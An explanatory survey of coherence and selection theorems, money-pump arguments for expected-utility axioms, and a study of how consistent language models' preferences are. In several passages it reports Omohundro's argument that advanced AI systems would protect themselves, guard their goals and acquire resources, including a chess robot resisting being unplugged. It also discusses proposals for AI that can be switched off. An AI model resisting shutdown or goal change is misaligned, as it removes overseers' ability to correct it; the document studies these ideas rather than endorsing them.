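# Coherence theorems, selection theorems and the good regulator theorem as predictions about any capable AI system

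## Background: predictions that do not depend on how a system is built

Researchers in cybernetics, economics and the theory of artificial intelligence have argued that any sufficiently capable system must have certain features, whether it is a neural network, a search program or something nobody has invented yet. Depending on the argument, the system must make choices that are consistent with one another, pursue goals, or contain a model of its world. These results are architecture-independent because their assumptions are about what a system does or achieves, not how engineers built or trained it.

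An experiment's findings about one AI model may not hold for its successor a year later. A result that doesn't depend on architecture would hold for both, and researchers could state it before the successor exists. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, compared this kind of knowledge with hydraulics. Engineers who understand pumping know what a heart ought to do and can measure how well a particular heart does it, whereas two centuries earlier people had assumed that whatever the heart did was the right way to pump blood. Conant and Ashby hoped that a theory of control would allow similar judgments about the brain.

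### Who made the claim

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby worked in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Their paper is about regulators, meaning anything that keeps outcomes good despite disturbances, such as an airport control tower in snow or the brain of a hunter shooting at a pheasant while the bird's angle and the wind keep changing. Engineers who designed regulators often began by modeling the thing they meant to control because it was convenient. Conant and Ashby set out to prove that a model was necessary. Under their assumptions, the simplest of the best possible regulators acts as a function of the states of the system it regulates, and in that sense is a model of it. They applied the result to the brain, writing that there could no longer be any question about whether it models its environment.

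The argument about consistent choice comes from economics. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices obey a few axioms chooses as though maximising the average of a numerical score. Economists adopted this as their standard model of a rational person. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), Stephen Omohundro applied it to machines. He argued that a system able to improve itself would converge on the architecture that von Neumann's economics describes.

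In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) noted that the classical proofs begin from axioms, and that it is hard to argue that a machine which evolved in some complicated way will obey them. He instead based the argument on what he called vulnerabilities, places where a system uses up resources with no benefit by its own standards. For example, someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will spend time and energy driving around the Bay and end up where they started. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design" would protect themselves, guard their own goals against change and acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, gives the example of a chess-playing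 robot that resists being unplugged because it can't play chess when it is off.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, put the argument more generally in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay for the explanatory website Arbital. He treats von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory as one of a large family of results, each linking the absence of some self-defeating behaviour to some form of consistency. In 2021 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a research programme on selection theorems, which are results about the kinds of agent or internal structure that a selection process favours across a broad class of environments. He counted both the economic and the cybernetic arguments among them.

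Since 2024, Richens, Everitt and colleagues have proved theorems whose conclusions resemble Conant and Ashby's. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes two of them. One concerns agents that keep choosing well when someone alters how their environment works, and the other concerns agents that can achieve a wide range of goals that take many steps. In both cases, an outsider can compute an approximate model of the agent's environment from the agent's responses alone.

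### The basic concepts

A preference is a tendency to take one option over another when both are available. A diner who always chooses onion pizza over pineapple prefers onion. Saying that a machine has a preference describes a pattern in its choices and does not imply that it has feelings.

A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability, such as a coin flip that pays one orange on heads and three plums on tails. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose that an apple has utility 1, an orange 2 and three plums 1.5. The coin flip then has an expected utility, or probability-weighted average, of ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75, and an agent with these utilities will give up an apple to take part. An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected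 utility. The scale of the numbers is arbitrary, since doubling every utility or adding ten to each changes no choice.

A representation theorem is a proof that choices obeying certain axioms fit the description of maximising some utility function. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is the best-known one, and its axioms are, in a phrase, that the agent can compare any two lotteries and does so without cycles, abrupt jumps or sensitivity to irrelevant side-bets. Yudkowsky's essay has an everyday case with the same flavour. Robert, an imaginary hospital administrator, has $100 million to spend and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If nobody could save more lives by moving his money around, then some price per life fits his decisions: he bought everything cheaper than that price and nothing dearer. (The fit is loose at the edges, because a good option may cost more than he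 has left.)

Robert's case also shows the difference between a statement about behaviour and a statement about internal structure. Suppose he accepted every option under $500,000 per life, rejected every option over $600,000, and had no options in between. Prices of $510,000 and $590,000 then describe his choices equally well. He may never have thought of a price at all, and may have moved money around until he could see no way to save anyone else. It is true that he behaves as if a life were worth $510,000, but the argument does not support the claim that he has that figure in mind.

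The same gap between behaviour and internal representation appears throughout the subject. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns only behaviour. Omohundro goes further, arguing that a self-improving system will write down its utility function explicitly because it must make its present goals clear to its future versions. That may be right, but it is a separate argument that does not rely on the theorem. Similarly, Levine points out that the theorem on agents in altered environments leaves open how, or even whether, the agent represents the recovered model internally.

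The remaining terms describe agents that act over time. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action, given what it has seen and any goal it has. A commuter's policy might be to take the coast road when the radio reports a jam and the motorway otherwise. Regret is the gap between the best achievable success rate and the agent's own, divided by the best achievable rate. If the commuter arrives on time on 72 mornings in 100, and the best possible rule would manage 90, the regret is 18/90, or 20 per cent. Levine uses the gap in utility, without the division. A world model is enough information to predict, within a stated error, what follows each action in each state. The commuter has one if they can predict, to within five minutes, how long the drive will take on each road at each hour.

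### Premise, theorem, bridge

Each argument in this family has three parts. The first is a premise that the agent performs well or cannot be exploited. The second is a theorem that derives a conclusion about the agent from an idealised version of that premise. The third is a reason to think that the systems people actually train will satisfy the premise closely enough for the conclusion to matter.

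| Argument | Premise | What the theorem adds | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent choice | No series of trades leaves the system worse off by its own preferences | The system chooses like an expected-utility maximiser | Competition, training or self-improvement removes wasteful choices |
| Good regulator | The system holds outcomes as steady as possible, by the simplest means | Its actions are a function of the states of what it regulates | Evolution or engineering produces regulators near this ideal |
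| World-model proofs | The system has low regret across a wide range of tasks or environments | Its policy determines an approximate world model | Capable AI systems reach that breadth and that level |

Anyone can check the theorem, so most disputes concern the other columns. The argument about consistent choice must also show separately that an unexploitable system satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, because the theorem starts from those axioms and does not involve trades or losses.

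An argument that applies to any architecture can still make substantial assumptions about the system. In his 2008 lecture, Omohundro said that he did not care whether a system consisted of neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. But he had just defined an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. His argument therefore gives no reason to believe that a future system will have goals, because the definition already assumes it.

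Omohundro argued that competition in markets and in evolution puts pressure only on weaknesses that come up in practice. His example was a male bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a competitor and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. If its ancestors had lived among shiny bumpers, evolution would have removed the habit. He argued that a self-improving machine would examine itself for every possible vulnerability, including those nobody has yet exploited, and fix them where the repair did not take too many resources. It would therefore come much closer to the economists' ideal of a rational agent than competition would bring it.

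Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* argues from optimisation in general and does not require the system to inspect itself. A strong and general enough optimisation process should have eliminated any inconsistency plain enough for a human to predict. This conclusion is weaker than Omohundro's, because it predicts only that people will not be able to foresee the agent's mistakes. The agent may still be inconsistent in ways too subtle for people to notice. Yudkowsky accepts this, since perfect consistency usually takes too much computation.

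In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gave four conditions for the risk of loss to make a real system more consistent. First, the system must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if the fault lies in a relation among all its preferences. Second, the realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority. Third, the system must respond to the prospect of loss by becoming more consistent, when it could instead conclude that losing the money was fine because each trade was a good one. Fourth, the system must be able to change its own preferences. Developers could change them instead, though they would have their own reasons to want the system's preferences to match theirs. AI Impacts concluded that the pressure towards consistency is real but possibly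 so weak that it is often irrelevant.

### Three different conclusions

Choosing consistently, pursuing goals and having a world model are separate properties, though writers on the subject often treat them as one. In everyday cases, one can occur without another.

Coherence here means that an agent's choices conform to the expected-utility axioms. It differs from goal-directedness, which Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. A person who always takes the option labelled A, whatever it contains, is perfectly consistent but not goal-directed in this sense. A company that goes through three chief executives with different views on everything pursues goals energetically but undoes much of its own work. Grace thinks that coherence and goal-directedness tend to increase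 together, but this is a claim about what usually happens to systems under pressure, and it needs support beyond the axioms.

A thermostat pursues a temperature, in a modest sense, but has nothing that deserves to be called a world model. If its output were wired to an air conditioner instead of the heater, as Levine suggests, it would cool the room it used to warm, because it has no representation of what each device does. A flight simulator predicts the effects of every movement of the controls but has no goal. The traveller whose circular preferences keep them travelling around the Bay may have a flawless map.

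A proof that competent agents have world models would not show that they have goals of their own, and a proof that they choose consistently would not show that they have a world model or a goal in any ordinary sense.

### Why language models are a hard test

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, in a text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Developers then tune this base model to follow instructions and satisfy human preferences. In recent years they have added training that shapes the model's personality and training that rewards correct answers in mathematics and code.

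Almost none of these arguments were developed with language models in mind. Von Neumann and Morgenstern were writing about economic choice, and Conant and Ashby about control towers and brains. Omohundro listed neural networks among his starting points but described a machine that rewrites itself. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* concerns a future AI whose utility function encodes value for states of affairs, and it explicitly excludes the reinforcement learning agents of its day. Predicting text does not require a system to trade, hold a quantity steady or reach a destination, so the premises do not obviously apply to a base model. They fit better after later training, which scores the model on whether it succeeds. Even then, Levine notes, agents often do not adopt the training reward as their own objective, especially in conditions that differ from those of training.

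This makes language models an informative case. Their developers did not set out to build expected-utility maximisers, so finding the predicted features in them would be better evidence for the arguments than finding the same features in a program designed to have them. Not finding them would be harder to interpret, because the claim is only about sufficiently capable systems. Unless the argument states in advance how much capability it needs, a defender can always reply that the model was not capable enough.

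## The money-pump argument for expected-utility maximisation

Omohundro wanted to replace the economists' axioms with a premise that is harder to deny, that a capable machine would not waste its own resources. Philosophers have worked out a stricter form of his argument. For each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, they try to construct a money pump against any agent that violates it. A money pump is a sequence of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off than if it had not traded at all. If every violation made an agent vulnerable to a money pump, then an agent that could not be pumped would obey all the axioms, and so would choose like an expected-utility maximiser.

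### The axioms and the theorem

The axioms concern an agent's preferences between lotteries. The notation X ≿ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y. The agent strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, when X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not. It is indifferent between them, written X ∼ Y, when both hold. The lottery pX + (1−p)Z yields X with probability p and Z otherwise.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
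|---|---|---|
| Completeness | X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X | Given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent |
| Transitivity | If X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z | Preferences line up in a single order |
| Continuity | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z for some p and q strictly between 0 and 1 | No outcome is so good or so bad that the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else |
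| Independence | If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z for every p strictly between 0 and 1 | Mixing the same third option into both sides leaves the preference as it was |

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function u gives each outcome o a number such that, for all lotteries X and Y,

X ≿ Y ⟺ Σ p_X(o) u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o) u(o),

where p_X(o) is the probability of o under X and the sums run over all outcomes.

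The proof constructs the utilities from the agent's preferences. Suppose the best outcome is a house and the worst is nothing, and give them utilities 1 and 0. For anything in between, such as a car, the axioms guarantee exactly one probability at which the agent is indifferent between the car for sure and that chance of the house. If the probability is 0.3, the car's utility is 0.3. By independence, the agent is also indifferent to replacing the car with a 30 per cent chance of the house in any lottery, so a coin flip between the car and nothing is equivalent to a 15 per cent chance of the house. Every lottery reduces to some chance of the house in this way, and the agent prefers the lottery with the larger chance.

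The theorem runs in both directions, so an agent that breaks even one axiom has no such function u. But it gives no reason to expect any particular machine to obey the axioms, so that reason has to come from the money-pump argument.

### Three pennies for a cup of coffee

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) argues for all four axioms. One of his examples is a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who prefers less sugar when she can't taste a difference. She can tell one lump from three, and prefers three. If A, B and C are cups with one, two and three lumps, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

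Suppose she is holding A. A trader offers her C in exchange for A and a penny, and she accepts because she prefers C to A. She also prefers B to C and A to B, so she then trades C and a penny for B, and B and a penny for A. She now has the cup she started with and three fewer pennies, and the trader can begin again. The pump works as long as each swap is worth more than a penny to her.

Levy (2014, *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*) traces the argument to Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes in 1955. In their example, someone has cyclic preferences over three academic posts, and the head of department charges them $25 for each change of mind.

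One would expect the victim to see what was happening. Gustafsson goes further and requires that the agent know every trade in advance, since losing money to someone who knows more than you doesn't show a fault in your preferences. This requirement defeats the three-penny version. The coffee drinker can use backward induction, working out what she would do at the last offer and reasoning back from there. If she holds B she will pay for A, so accepting the second trade would leave her with A and three pennies poorer. She would rather keep C and be one penny poorer, so she makes the first trade, refuses the second, and finishes with a cup she prefers to the one she began with.

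Gustafsson repairs the argument by having the trader ask for payment at the start. The trader first offers to go away for a penny, leaving the agent with A. If she refuses, he offers to swap A for B, and if she refuses that, to swap A for C. She knows she would accept C at the end, so refusing B means getting C. Since she prefers B to C, she would accept B. Refusing to pay the penny therefore means getting B, and she prefers A minus a penny to B. So she pays, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. If her preferences stay the same as small sums change hands, a longer version of the scheme costs her more than a million dollars.

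In his money-pump argument, Gustafsson assumes that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free. He also assumes that rational preferences must not lead to such a payment in any possible situation, however unlikely. A third assumption, which he calls Decision-Tree Separability, is that a rational choice depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on what it has already passed up. He says he is not arguing that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. A prediction about AI systems needs a claim of that kind, because those systems will meet only a few of the possible situations.

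In 2013 Gustafsson had also proposed a version with no trader. Someone with cyclic preferences who must choose from A, B and C together will prefer some other option to whichever one they pick. Levy replied that preferences between pairs need not settle a choice among three. In an example he borrowed from the philosopher John Broome, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying home (which would seem cowardly), and staying home to Rome. Offered all three, Maurice can happily choose Rome, because going there seems cultured and not cowardly.

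Maurice's cycle also disappears if staying at home instead of climbing counts as a different outcome from staying at home instead of seeing Rome. Without a limit on splitting outcomes in this way, no behaviour could count as cyclic. Gustafsson limits it by treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. This helps with people, because we share views on what it is reasonable for them to care about, but it's less clear how anyone would apply it to a machine.

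### Pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity

An agent can break transitivity without having a cycle of strict preferences. It might prefer A to B and B to C but be indifferent between A and C. Gustafsson turns this into a cycle by replacing A with a slightly worse version, A−. If the change is small enough, the agent still prefers A− to B. Because it was indifferent between A and C, it should now prefer C to A−. It then prefers A− to B, B to C, and C to A−, so the trader can proceed as he did with the coffee drinker.

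Many people's choices break independence. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, people often prefer a sure $1 million to a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million replaced by nothing in both, so anyone who obeys independence and prefers the sure $1 million would also prefer the 11 per cent chance of $1 million.

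The simplest money pump for independence exploits an outright preference reversal. Suppose an agent prefers an orange to an apple, but prefers a coin flip between an apple and plums to a coin flip between an orange and plums. It owns the apple-or-plums flip, and a trader offers to go away for a penny. If the agent refuses, the trader will toss the coin and, if the agent wins the apple, offer to swap it for an orange. The agent knows it would accept, so refusing to pay amounts to taking the orange-or-plums flip. It likes that flip less, so it pays the penny, even though it could have kept its original flip for free by refusing both offers. This pump requires neither completeness nor transitivity. However, the theorem needs a stronger form of independence that also rules out a strict preference turning into indifference, and Gustafsson's argument for that form relies on both.

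For continuity, Gustafsson has only what he calls "almost a money-pump argument". His example is someone who prefers two candy bars to one and prefers either to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death, however small, for the second bar. This person would pay a fixed sum to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk of death, and the same sum to remove a risk a thousand times smaller. The payment does buy a lower risk of death, so the trader isn't quite getting money for nothing. Gustafsson accepts that the principle he needs here may be less plausible than the one behind the other pumps, though he still finds it compelling.

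### An agent that cannot compare

Completeness is the axiom that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent that does neither has a preference gap. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, illustrates the difference between indifference and a gap. Someone who is indifferent between two $10 pots will choose the first as soon as you add a dollar to it. Someone torn between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may be just as torn after you add a dollar to the egg, in which case they have a preference gap. Completeness can seem trivial because an agent faced with two options has to do something, but an agent can choose an option without preferring it or being indifferent.

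Let A be the egg, A− the egg with a dollar less, and B the album. The egg's owner prefers A to A− and has a preference gap between B and each of them. A trader offers her the album for the egg. She has no preference against this, so she may accept. He then offers the egg back for the album and a dollar, and she has no preference against that either. If she accepts both offers, she ends up with A− when she could have kept A. Her strategy is dominated, meaning that another available strategy is better in some respect and worse in none.

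Unlike the coffee drinker, she could have refused either trade without going against her preferences. Gustafsson concedes that this makes the scheme a poor one for the trader, who may simply end up having swapped an album for an egg. He also argues that a careful person would refuse the first trade, since it might leave her with A− and can't lead to anything she prefers to A. But he then builds a second pump that turns this caution against her. The trader makes four offers in order, and accepting any of them ends the business:

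1. Keep the egg and pay a dollar (A−).
2. Keep the egg and pay two dollars.
3. Swap the egg for the album (B).
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay a dollar.

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps the egg for free. At the fourth offer she has a gap between the options and might choose either. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with the album but a dollar poorer, and could not lead to anything she prefers to the album, so, being cautious, she accepts the album. Knowing this, at the second offer she is in effect choosing between the album and the egg less two dollars, where she again has a gap and might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore cost her two dollars and can't lead to anything she prefers to A−, so this time her caution requires her to pay the dollar.

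### Thornley's objection

In 2023 Thornley challenged the use of these arguments in AI safety. Writers in the field often refer to "coherence theorems", meaning proofs that any agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found that none of them proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about dominated strategies, and neither is a similar one by Leonard Savage that derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences. Dutch book theorems show that an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, but they constrain only beliefs, not preferences. Thornley argued that Omohundro's derivation leaves out completeness and continuity. Gustafsson does argue for the right axioms, but his conclusions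 depend on contestable assumptions about rational choice, so they are arguments and not theorems.

Thornley also argues that an agent with preference gaps can escape the pump for completeness by never taking an option that it disprefers to one it has already turned down.

The rule works for the egg owner. When she swaps the egg for the album, she turns down A. The trader then offers her A−, which she likes less than A, so she refuses and keeps the album. She has no preference between the album and A−, so refusing doesn't go against her preferences. She also doesn't end up with anything she likes less than the egg.

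The rule also defeats the four-offer pump. Once she has refused to pay one dollar for the egg, she won't pay two, and once she has refused the album, she won't take the album and pay a dollar. Under the rule, refusing the first offer can lead only to the album or to the free egg, so she has no reason to pay.

The rule helps the coffee drinker less. If she refuses to pay the penny and then refuses B, the rule excludes C, because she prefers B to C. She keeps A and her money, but only by choosing A over C when she prefers C. Gustafsson objects to this kind of resolve on the grounds that it is irrational to choose against your own preference at the moment of choice. That objection does not apply to the egg owner's use of the rule.

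Thornley has a short proof that the rule never makes a far-sighted agent act against a strict preference. Suppose the agent passes up A to reach a choice between B and C. The rule could make the agent act against a strict preference only if it excluded B, because the agent prefers A to B, and left C, even though the agent prefers B to C. If strict preferences are transitive, the agent then prefers A to both B and C, so a far-sighted agent would have taken A.

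The proof assumes that the agent knows what offers are coming, as do Gustafsson's money pumps. An agent that didn't know might pass up A and find only worse options ahead, but Thornley would attribute that loss to its ignorance rather than its preferences. Real systems seldom know what they will be offered, so neither the pumps nor the proof describes them exactly.

Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, continuity and the strong form of independence all assume completeness, so they no longer apply if completeness is rejected. His arguments against cycles of strict preference and against outright reversals do not assume it, so an agent with preference gaps must still avoid both or be vulnerable to a money pump.

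### Agents without memory

Thornley's rule requires the agent to keep track of what it has turned down. The money-pump arguments exclude such a rule by assuming Decision-Tree Separability, which lets the agent remember its past choices but not let them affect what it does next. Critics have long thought this assumption unrealistic. Levy cites the philosopher Frederic Schick, who suggested in 1986 that after a couple of trades the victim would "get the drift" and stop, and Edward McClennen, who suggested in 1990 that the victim could resolve in advance not to make the full set of trades.

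Gustafsson discusses six ways of sticking to a plan, and the closest to Thornley's rule is to follow the plan unless you prefer to depart from it. He accepts that a rational requirement to do this would block his pump for completeness, but he doesn't think there is one. Suppose the egg owner planned to keep the egg and has reached the fourth offer. At the start, her only reason for ruling out the album less a dollar was that she could have had the album without paying. That option is gone, and Gustafsson regards it as a sunk cost, so he sees nothing irrational in accepting the fourth offer.

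This is a reasonable reply if the question is what rationality demands, but it does much less to support a prediction about machines. The prediction requires that capable systems can't avoid dominated strategies without completing their preferences. A system that keeps a record of its refusals can do so, whether or not rationality obliges it to consult the record. One could still argue that a complete set of preferences would be simpler to build. Gustafsson compares completeness to a calculator, which doesn't store every sum but has a procedure for working out any sum. Whether such a procedure is simpler to build than a memory of past refusals probably depends on the system.

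### Yudkowsky's reply and the complete class theorem

Yudkowsky replied that the missing coherence theorem was easy to supply, starting from the complete class theorem from statistics. Suppose someone must choose what to take before knowing the weather. An umbrella is worth 4 to them if it rains and 2 if it doesn't, a raincoat is worth 1 and 3, and taking neither is worth 0 and 5. Flipping a coin between the umbrella and taking neither gives an average of 2 in the rain and 3.5 in the dry. The raincoat is dominated because this is better in both kinds of weather.

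No forecast would make the raincoat the best choice either. It beats going without only if the chance of rain is above two thirds, and it beats the umbrella only if the chance is below a quarter. The umbrella is best when the chance of rain is above three sevenths, and going without is best when the chance is lower. More generally, by the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility under some set of probabilities that gives every circumstance a positive chance.

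The example starts with a number for each result, so it assumes that the agent can compare every result with every other. Thornley objected that the theorem assumes completeness and transitivity. Yudkowsky proposed to use money pumps to argue for both. For transitivity, he used the three-penny cycle. For completeness, he said that he would swap any two options the agent couldn't compare in whichever direction helped to complete a pump, and that an agent with no preference would have no reason to object.

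Thornley answered that the three-penny cycle is an argument only against cyclic preferences, and that ruling those out does not establish transitivity. He added that an agent following his rule would object to some of the swaps. Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that was neither dominated nor describable as an expected-utility maximiser. He compared Thornley's case to pointing at a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences. Thornley replied that a rock can be described as indifferent between everything, which would make its preferences complete.

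Another participant in the discussion offered an example closer to what Yudkowsky wanted. An agent collects apples and bananas, and prefers one basket to another only if it contains at least as many of each fruit and more of one. If the agent also follows Thornley's rule, it steadily accumulates fruit and can't be pumped in the way Yudkowsky described, although no utility function captures its preferences. The participant asked what advantage an expected-utility maximiser would have over it. The example shows that such an agent is possible, but not that training would produce one.

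A different reply is that the rule removes the preferential gap it is supposed to protect. After giving up the egg, the owner will reliably keep the album rather than take the egg less a dollar. If preferring one thing to another just means reliably choosing it, she now prefers the album. Thornley answered first that a preference may involve more than reliable choice. An agent that prefers the album to the egg less a dollar might also be expected to take any opportunity to shift probability from the egg less a dollar to the album, and the rule doesn't make it do that. His second answer was that even if the rule does create preferences, it creates them one at a time, as the agent meets choices arranged like a pump, whereas a utility maximiser must have them all from the beginning.

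A critic then suggested that the trader could exploit an agent that didn't shift probabilities by offering it mixtures of A− and B. This doesn't seem to work against the egg owner. The rule excludes any mixture she disprefers to the egg, so accepting a mixture never leaves her with something she likes less than what she gave up.

### Committees and contracts

Wentworth reached a similar view with a different argument in 2019. He described an agent that keeps whichever pizza it has, pepperoni or mushroom, and never trades one for the other. No utility function over toppings describes this agent, but nobody can money-pump it. He argued that any such agent behaves like a committee whose members each have a utility function and can each veto a trade. In his example, one member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushroom.

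The same picture covers agents with internal state, whose preferences can depend on past events. A traveller might prefer New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, and Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. Wentworth's main example was a financial market in which each trader maximises some objective and no arbitrage opportunities remain. The distribution of wealth among the traders depends on the history of trading, so the market as a whole can hold different portfolios at the same prices. Nau (2006), in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, proved a counterpart in statistics: removing completeness from a standard set of axioms leaves an agent whose preferences are represented by a set of expected-utility functions instead of one.

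Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) imagine that John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they have a gap between anchovy and each of the other two. This is the same pattern as the egg, the egg less a dollar, and the album. John will refuse to swap mushroom for anchovy, and David will refuse to swap anchovy for pepperoni. They can therefore be stuck with mushroom even when they could get pepperoni by trading through anchovy.

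John and David can solve this with a contract. John gives up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on moving from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that, over a hundred evenings, John's concession would turn ten mushroom pizzas into anchovy and David's would turn twenty anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. They can toss a coin to decide whether David's concession applies, so that it affects ten pizzas on average. The expected number of anchovy pizzas then stays the same, while on average there are ten fewer mushroom pizzas and ten more pepperoni, which both prefer. Wentworth and Lorell argue that any agent with this pattern of gaps in its preferences has a similar reason to commit to more complete ones, and that the process stops only when the agent has become a utility maximiser.

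They present this as an intuitive argument, not a rigorous one, and list its weak points. It assumes that the committee's members agree about which trades are coming, and that the members ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract. They think the second assumption could be realistic if a designer, evolution or a training process sets the preferences beforehand.

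The system in the pizza example misses a gain, whereas a money pump inflicts a loss. The characters in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* disagree about whether this difference matters. The character who stands for Wentworth says that competition removes systems that others can pump for resources, but that there is no similarly strong pressure against preferences that depend on history. His opponent answers that a sufficiently capable system would not pass up free valuables either.

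Gustafsson gives a reason not to treat every missed gain as a defect. He imagines an endless series of offers, each for more money than the last, in which anyone who accepts them all has to give everything back and pay a penalty. Whenever a person stops, they could have had more by continuing a little longer, yet there is nothing wrong with preferring more money to less. His reason applies only to endless series, but John and David face three offers and have a better plan available.

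They may not need to complete their preferences to follow it. Suppose the egg owner has already lost a dollar and holds A−, and someone will offer her the album for it, then an egg and a dollar for the album. If she trades only when she strictly prefers the new item, she will refuse the album. If she considers the whole sequence, she will see that it leads from A− to A, which she prefers, and she will make both trades. She still has no preference between the album and either version of the egg. She refused in the first case because of her policy of staying put whenever she has no preference, and she can drop that policy without filling the gap in her preferences.

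Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a formal version of this reply. He proves that an agent with preference gaps cannot be exploited if it follows his rule for choosing, whatever the size or complexity of the sequence of choices. He also rejects Wentworth and Lorell's claim that gaps lead to dominated strategies. His results don't indicate how likely a real system is to follow the rule.

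In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a reader objected that the rule does complete the agent's preferences, only at the start. The same worry applies to Thornley's rule over a longer period. Someone who turns down the egg today can't accept the egg minus a dollar next year, so each refusal can leave fewer gaps in their preferences. An agent that lived long enough and saw enough offers might become hard to distinguish from a utility maximiser. But which maximiser it resembled would depend on the order in which it met its choices, so an observer couldn't have worked out its utility function in advance.

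The dispute matters in practice because Thornley wants to use preference gaps to build AI systems that people can switch off. A system with complete preferences will try to cause or prevent its own shutdown unless it is exactly indifferent between shutting down and staying on, and any small change in its circumstances would end that indifference. A preference gap would survive small changes. Wentworth and Lorell took up the question partly in response to this proposal, and thought their argument counted against it. If Petersen is right, a system could keep such gaps without pursuing dominated strategies, and designers would instead have to worry about whether training could produce the gaps and whether they would last.

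## How consistent the choices of language models are

If the money-pump argument describes real systems, their choices should become more consistent as they become more capable. Language models are convenient for testing this because developers release them in many sizes, and a researcher can ask each one the same question hundreds of times.

### One utility function for 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They gave 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models pairs of these outcomes and asked which state of the world they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the two outcomes, because some models favour a particular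 letter. For each pair, they could then calculate how often a model chose one outcome over the other, for example the kayak over a horse in 70 per cent of its answers. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, a program concentrated on the pairs where the model's choices looked almost evenly split and that it had asked about least.

Mazeika and colleagues call preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive. Their definition is weaker than the one used here, which also covers choices between lotteries.

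The measure of completeness is a model's average confidence over many pairs of options. A model that picks the kayak in 19 answers out of 20 is confident, and one that picks it in 10 is not. Larger models were more confident. But an agent that is exactly indifferent between two outcomes satisfies the completeness axiom and would still score badly. An agent with a preference gap violates the axiom, but it might give the same letter every time, since it has to pick one, and so score well. To tell indifference from a gap, one has to improve an option slightly and see whether the choice changes, as with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album.

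For transitivity, they drew sets of three outcomes at random and computed the probability that the model's choices formed a cycle. Two of the eight possible ways to answer the three pairwise questions are cycles, so a model choosing at random would produce one 25 per cent of the time. For the largest models the rate was below 1 per cent. That is much better than chance, but the 500 outcomes include things as different as asteroid strikes and free kayaks, so many of the triples must have been easy to order consistently.

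They then fitted a utility function. In their model the utility of each outcome x varies from one answer to the next around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the kayak's average is 1.0, the horse's is 0.4, and the square root in the denominator is 0.6, the kayak is one unit ahead and the model should choose it about 84 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues counted how often the fitted function and the language model had the same favourite in a pair. The agreement rose steadily with scale, for which they mostly used a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

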